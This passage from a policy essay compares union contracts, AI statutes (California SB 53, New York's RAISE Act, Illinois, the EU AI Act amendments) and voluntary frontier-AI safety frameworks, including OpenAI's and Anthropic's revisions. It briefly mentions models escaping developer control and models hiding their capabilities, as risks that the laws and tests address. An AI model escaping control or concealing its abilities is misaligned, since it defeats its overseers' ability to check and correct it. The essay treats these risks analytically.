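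The statute was also ahead of the contract in its definition of a replica. The definition never depended on a scan or on the actor's help, so the statute didn't need the contract's 2026 amendment on replicas made from existing footage. Permanent wording can last well if the drafters define the result and not the method of producing it.

Legislatures can also act quickly. Kalra's proposal, AB 2602, took a year from its first appearance to the governor's signature, which is shorter than any contract term. But nobody has to revisit the law in 2030, while the actors' contract will force the studios and the union to negotiate again that year. Those talks may still be mostly about health insurance.

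A general law also has to withstand constitutional objections that a contract avoids, because the parties to a contract consent to its limits. Studios can agree to limit how they use an actor's likeness, but when California imposed a limit on everyone, it had to make exceptions for documentaries, satire and biography. Some narrowing is reasonable when a law binds people who had no say in the bargain.

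Moving a rule from a contract into law also changes who enforces it. Under the contract, a union with lawyers and experience of earlier disputes can bring a grievance. AB 2602 only makes a clause unenforceable, so a non-union performer has to discover the replica, find a lawyer and argue that the clause is void. To get money, she then needs another legal right, such as California's existing right of publicity. The performers this law was meant to help are the least likely to be able to do all this.

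The union also loses something, because it can't offer studios a concession on a protection that every performer has by law, but it no longer has to use bargaining power to secure that protection. California mostly avoided this tradeoff by exempting union contracts. If the film contract expired in June 2030 without a successor, a court might have to decide whether the exemption had lapsed with it, and whether the statute had become the minimum for union actors too.

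## How do they compare with statutes and voluntary commitments?

Most companies that build or use AI have no collective agreement covering it. Their rules come from statutes or from voluntary commitments, which are public promises by AI companies that no counterparty can enforce as a contract. The most comparable statutes are recent laws on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and the European Union's AI Act covers similar models along with many other uses of AI.

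| | Collective agreement | Statute | Voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to the rule | The union and the employer | Lawmakers, but not the companies | The company alone |
| Who is covered | Signatories and the workers the union represents | Every company that meets the legal definition | The company that made the promise |
| What triggers revision | The end date, or both sides' agreement before then | Political pressure, and sometimes a required review or an expiry date | The company's own decision |
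| Who can enforce it | The union, usually through arbitration | Usually a public authority | Nobody, unless a law makes it binding |
| Sanction | Compensation and orders to comply, sometimes fines or a strike | Fines | Bad publicity |
| Time to change a rule | A few months of bargaining, after a wait of up to six years | From about eight months to several years | As little as a day |

The three differ mainly in who has to agree to them. A company can withdraw its own voluntary commitment without anyone else's agreement, but a studio that dislikes the actors' consent rules has to persuade the union to change them. A statute can bind companies that object, but those companies can lobby to weaken or delay it, and several have succeeded.

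### State laws on frontier AI

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the company deals with catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

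Under California's SB 53, each company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and the law doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model until outside experts have tested whether it helps people make biological weapons. The attorney general can sue if the developer skips the test, but if the developer deletes the promise first, it only has to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

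The duty to give reasons has some value, since journalists and legislators will read them, and the law also prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance. But the company still decides what it has to comply with, whereas the dock employers can't shorten the approval procedure for new cranes by publishing an explanation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. However, the legislature has already cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million,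 as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The cuts brought the act closer to California's law.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in early July 2026, goes further by requiring audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The maximum fines match New York's.

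The audit is a better way to find hidden breaches than most AI clauses in union contracts, because the auditor doesn't need a tip. But the auditor will judge a developer's conduct mainly against the framework the developer wrote, and so could find full compliance with a poor framework.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of a developer that barely qualifies as large. The dock contract's penalty of $10,000 a day would reach the same amount after 100 days, and a terminal operator is usually a much smaller business than a leading AI company. A court could count several violations, which would increase the total. Only the attorneys general can seek the penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In California, employees who suffer retaliation for reporting safety problems can bring their own lawsuits, but a member of the public who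 thinks a developer has broken its framework can only complain to the state, which may not act.

None of the three laws forces lawmakers to revisit the rules. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature may ignore them. The definitions will need attention because their threshold of 10²⁶ operations measures how much computing a developer used, not what the model can do, so a dangerous model could fall below it as training becomes more efficient. An engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* similarly required yearly reports with any recommended updates from 2029.

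### The European Union changes its timetable

The EU AI Act has larger fines and a broader scope than California's law. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's limit for one violation.

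The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them (Euronews (2025)). The European Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament (2026)), and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the amendment the first formal set of changes to the Act.

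The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start date of duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. These reasons are plausible, since a company can hardly prove that it meets a standard that doesn't exist yet. But the change gives recruiters 16 more months to use these systems before the duties apply.

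The same amendment also tightened the law by banning AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A system built for other purposes can also fall under the ban if its provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions against such images. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Legislators can therefore add a rule quite quickly when public concern is strong and few companies want to defend the practice.

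Colorado replaced a major AI law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in 2024 but asked the legislature to revisit it before its start date in February 2026. Legislators couldn't agree on changes in their 2025 session and, in a special session, only delayed the law until June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a lighter replacement that starts in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A start date can therefore work rather like an expiry date, because it gives opponents a deadline and a reason to bargain. But the Colorado law's opponents gained each time the legislature could agree only on delay, whereas an employer whose union contract expires faces a possible strike.

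### Laws that expire

A legislature can also give a law an end date. Colorado adopted the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. Each listed agency would close on a set date unless the legislature renewed it. In a 1990 survey, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that about a dozen states had since repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Reviews took a lot of staff time, and most agencies survived them.

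The standard account of how end dates change lawmaking is *Temporary Legislation* (2007), by the legal scholar Jacob Gersen. Unlike a permanent law, a temporary one lapses unless legislators renew it. Since blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, the end date shifts power to people who prefer no law. Gersen still thought temporary laws useful for newly recognised risks, because legislators can act early and then decide again when they know more.

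In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), which compares practice in several countries, Sofia Ranchordás recommends end dates for rules on new technologies if legislators plan an evaluation and collect evidence for it. Legislators often use end dates for other purposes, such as winning over colleagues who would vote against a permanent law. Antonios Kouroutakis examines British examples in *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017). Parliament has often attached such clauses to emergency powers.

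Temporary laws tend to fail either because they are renewed routinely or because they lapse through inaction. In 2005 Britain's Parliament let ministers impose "control orders" on terrorism suspects, a power that would lapse each year unless both houses renewed it. They renewed it every year until a new law replaced it in 2011. In the US, a programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorist attack expired in July 2023 because Congress hadn't passed an extension, though Congress hadn't voted that the programme was unnecessary. A temporary law on catastrophic AI risk could also lapse through inaction.

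A collective agreement is less likely than a statute to lapse by accident, partly because it covers so much else. Dock employers need a new contract to secure labour and industrial peace, so they can't simply let the automation rules run out. An AI statute usually contains nothing that its opponents need. This benefit of bundling partly offsets its drawback, which is that AI competes with wages and health care for negotiators' attention.

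Utah's AI Policy Act is a rare AI law with an expiry date. The act, which requires some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI and created a state AI office, was originally due to end in May 2025. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) postponed the expiry and made no other change to the act, but a separate bill in the same session narrowed the disclosure duty. The Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) now lists 1 July 2027 as the day the act ends, so legislators will have to decide again whether to extend it in their 2027 session at the latest.

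The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend some details, such as the criteria for high-risk systems, without a new law. These powers last for five years and then renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council of member states objects at least three months before the five years end. The Commission must submit a report nine months before that date. Renewing by default prevents the powers from lapsing by accident, but it also makes routine renewal almost certain, because they continue even if nobody reads the report.

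Congress could put a time limit on a ban on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. If such a ban expired, states would regain their powers unless Congress acted again, so inaction would help people who want more regulation.

### What companies promised and what they did

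In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and share information about risks. They said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. This is a kind of end date, but no one is responsible for deciding when the condition is met.

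*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording of the eight commitments, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. Two researchers independently scored each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

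The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Protecting model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17% and eleven companies scoring zero.

These scores measure public evidence of compliance rather than compliance itself. Most of the commitments didn't oblige companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The scoring was also generous in places. Companies that don't make images or audio got full marks for watermarking them, and Meta got credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, even though its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything,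 since a company might have tested its models without them.

Outsiders could not check most of the voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues found the wording on "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" so broad that they questioned whether such commitments meant anything. Hollywood contracts also have vague terms, such as "significant additional value", but an arbitrator can give those terms a binding meaning in a dispute.

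At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise, and 20 eventually agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish safety frameworks. In extreme cases, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below their thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, more than half of them in 2025. According to the update, the frameworks focus mainly on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. They barely cover jobs, pay or performers' likenesses, so they hardly overlap with collective agreements.

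Published frameworks can also be weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. The median score was about 18%, while a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%. The criteria are demanding because they draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have had decades to learn what goes wrong. But companies could do much better by copying one another, and that finding doesn't depend much on how demanding the criteria are.

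Stelling and colleagues also found commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept them. SB 53 may make this worse, because California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove precise promises from the document.

### How companies revise their own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks several times without needing anyone else's consent. In April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for and guards against severe risks. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.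 It also removed persuasion from the list of dangers the framework tracks, and said it would handle that risk through its usage policies and other means.

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. After the change, ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against some employees with access to the systems that hold model weights. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic would otherwise have missed its own standard. But under a collective agreement, a studio would need the union's consent to redefine "digital replica" a week before using one, and the union would be unlikely to give it.

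The larger change came in February 2026, with version 3 of the policy. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to hold back a model or pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 dropped the general promise to pause alone and separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised regular risk reports and a public plan for improving its safety work.

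Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, less careful companies would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also argued that some of its higher safeguards might be impossible for a single company to achieve, and that tests of dangerous abilities had been less conclusive than it had hoped. Wang and colleagues mention other advantages of voluntary measures, such as trying different approaches and using one policy across countries with different laws.

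Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, but it supports binding all the competitors at once. The Hollywood studios had the same problem on a smaller scale and solved it by bargaining as a group. AI companies have no such arrangement. If they agreed among themselves to slow down, they could face antitrust claims, while US law largely protects employers that negotiate working conditions jointly with a union. Competing AI companies would therefore probably need a statute, or at least a government's approval, to make a joint promise binding.

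Uncertainty about testing is a better reason for flexibility. A law that fixed a particular test in 2023 would now be out of date, and a developer that discovers a better test should be able to adopt it the same day. This justifies letting companies change their methods quickly, but not letting them lower the level of protection without anyone else's agreement.

Outside evaluators can make a voluntary commitment easier to check. METR, an independent evaluator, relied on internal information from Anthropic to estimate how fast the company's models are improving. Evaluators embedded in a company can see much more than its public reports show, including evidence it would never publish. But they are there with the company's permission, on terms it has negotiated, and they can't order it to delay a release. A union's access is usually narrower, though the law requires an employer to give the union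 information it needs to enforce the contract. The federal government's review of new frontier models, set up by an order President Trump signed in June 2026, is also voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins.

### Is bargaining quicker than law?

UNI Europa, a federation of service workers' unions, argues that bargaining can keep up with AI when legislation can't. In IPS Journal in 2025, its regional secretary, Oliver Roethig, called collective bargaining "nimble" and contrasted it with the AI Act, which he said would not fully apply until 2027. He cited a German actors' agreement on generative AI, a manifesto co-written by Deutsche Telekom's works council and an Italian agreement on testing an AI assistant in customer service.

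Roethig's examples show that bargaining can produce rules, but he gave no dates from which to judge its speed. A manifesto is also weaker than a contract. He was wrong that the AI Act "doesn't even regulate" AI's effects in the workplace, since the Act's high-risk uses include recruitment, promotion, dismissal and monitoring workers. But his point about timing has become stronger, because the EU has since postponed the duties that apply to those uses.

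The table measures some of the main cases from the first formal step to the date the rule took effect.

| Rule | First formal step | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' first AI article | Talks open, March 2023 | September 2023 | 6 months |
| AI terms for large video games | Old agreement ends, November 2022 | July 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| Actors' revised AI rules | Talks open, February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 months |
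| California's AB 2602 on replica contracts | First bill, September 2023 | January 2025 | 16 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| EU duties for AI in recruitment | Proposal, April 2021 | Due December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| EU amendment delaying those duties | Proposal, November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |

Bargaining was clearly quicker for the writers, whose AI article took effect about ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But they were lucky that their old contract expired five months after the release. If it had expired in 2025, they would have had much less power to demand an AI article before then.

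The claim looks weakest on revision. The actors took five months to renegotiate in 2026, but they had known about some of the gaps since November 2023 and had to wait for the contract to end. The new consent rule on dubbing starts only in July 2027, more than three and a half years after the union first accepted the exception. California could have amended SB 53 in any session during that time. Starting the count with SB 53 also makes legislation look faster, because the bill followed a stricter one that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Counted from that earlier bill, the process took almost two years.

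The table also leaves out failed attempts, such as the AI clause that Harvard refused and the Washington State bill on public-sector bargaining. Bargaining and legislation both often end without a rule, and no one has a good count of how often. A statute can also cover many companies at once, as SB 53 did with every developer above its thresholds, whereas unions would have to repeat the writers' success in each workplace. In *Unions*, a response to Roethig published by the employers' association HR Policy Global, Hayes accepts that bargaining is agile but doubts that it can have much effect because so few private-sector workers belong to unions.

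The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Roethig's. Bargaining can produce a first AI rule faster than legislation if a strong union's contract is about to expire. A legislature can amend an existing law at any time, though nothing forces it to.

### Which problems suit which instrument

Collective agreements work best when the people affected by AI take part in the negotiations, know the work and can refuse to do it. Longshoremen know how many people it takes to run a yard crane safely. Writers know that the order in which a chatbot and a person work on a script decides who gets paid for the first draft. A legislature would struggle to write such detailed rules for one industry, and they would quickly become outdated. The parties can also make trades. For example, a performer may accept a digital replica of herself for the right fee without harming the public interest.

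The same freedom to trade is a problem when AI endangers people outside the contract. A union might reasonably accept weaker safety tests in exchange for higher pay, but the people at risk from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would get none of the money. A staff contract also couldn't bind a rival laboratory that has no union. Catastrophic risk therefore needs a law that covers every company able to cause it, preferably in more than one country. The existing state laws do this only in part, because they require companies to describe and follow their own precautions.

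Company frameworks are most useful where nobody yet knows the right rule. Researchers are still learning how to tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon or is hiding what it can do, and a company can update its tests as soon as the methods improve. Frameworks are less suited to setting limits on risk, because a company that profits from exposing the public to greater risk shouldn't be the one to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

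Collective agreements are well suited to governing the use of a film actor's likeness, which is a matter of pay and working conditions. A private person whose face appears in a fake sexual image has no employer to bargain with over it, but the EU's new ban protects her. Other problems need both a statute and a contract. Software that helps to decide whom to dismiss affects workers with and without unions, so a statute can protect everyone from the worst uses, while a contract can decide how managers use the software in a particular workplace.

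### Combining the instruments

The simplest way to combine them is for a statute to set minimum protections and a collective agreement to settle the details. The union could negotiate stronger protections than the statute requires, but not weaker ones. Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows this by permitting national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. For example, a law could require employers to notify workers before using software in dismissals and to have a human make the final decision. An agreement could then settle how much notice workers get, what data they can see and which manager decides.

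California's AB 2602 defers to any union contract that expressly addresses digital replicas, even if the contract offers weaker protection. A compromise would let a contract replace the statute's procedures but not its basic requirement of consent. Federal labour law would still limit how far a US state could regulate bargaining itself.

Another combination turns a company's promise into an obligation. SB 53 does this for safety frameworks, but the company can rewrite the promise. The EU's 2026 amendment has a stronger version for AI systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. Under the new Article 75b, a company under investigation can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding or reject them if they wouldn't ensure compliance. The company can't change binding commitments alone, and the AI Office can fine it for breaking them. The AI Office can also reopen the case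 if the facts change materially, so neither side has to wait for an end date to revise the terms. This resembles a contract with a reopener, with a public authority in place of the union.

California could borrow this idea without writing detailed safety rules into law. A company could still strengthen its framework or improve its tests immediately, but to lower a threshold or remove a safeguard, it would have to give notice and wait for a regulator to object or agree. The main difficulty is deciding which changes weaken a framework. A company might replace an old test with a better one that produces fewer warnings, and the regulator would need enough expertise to distinguish that from a weaker test.

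A union contract at an AI company could require the company to follow its published safety framework for the length of the term and to get the union's agreement before weakening it, much as Politico's contract tied AI to the company's editorial standards. Employees could then enforce the framework from inside, with better information than a state attorney general is likely to have. US law probably wouldn't force a company to bargain over such a clause, so the staff would need enough leverage to persuade it.
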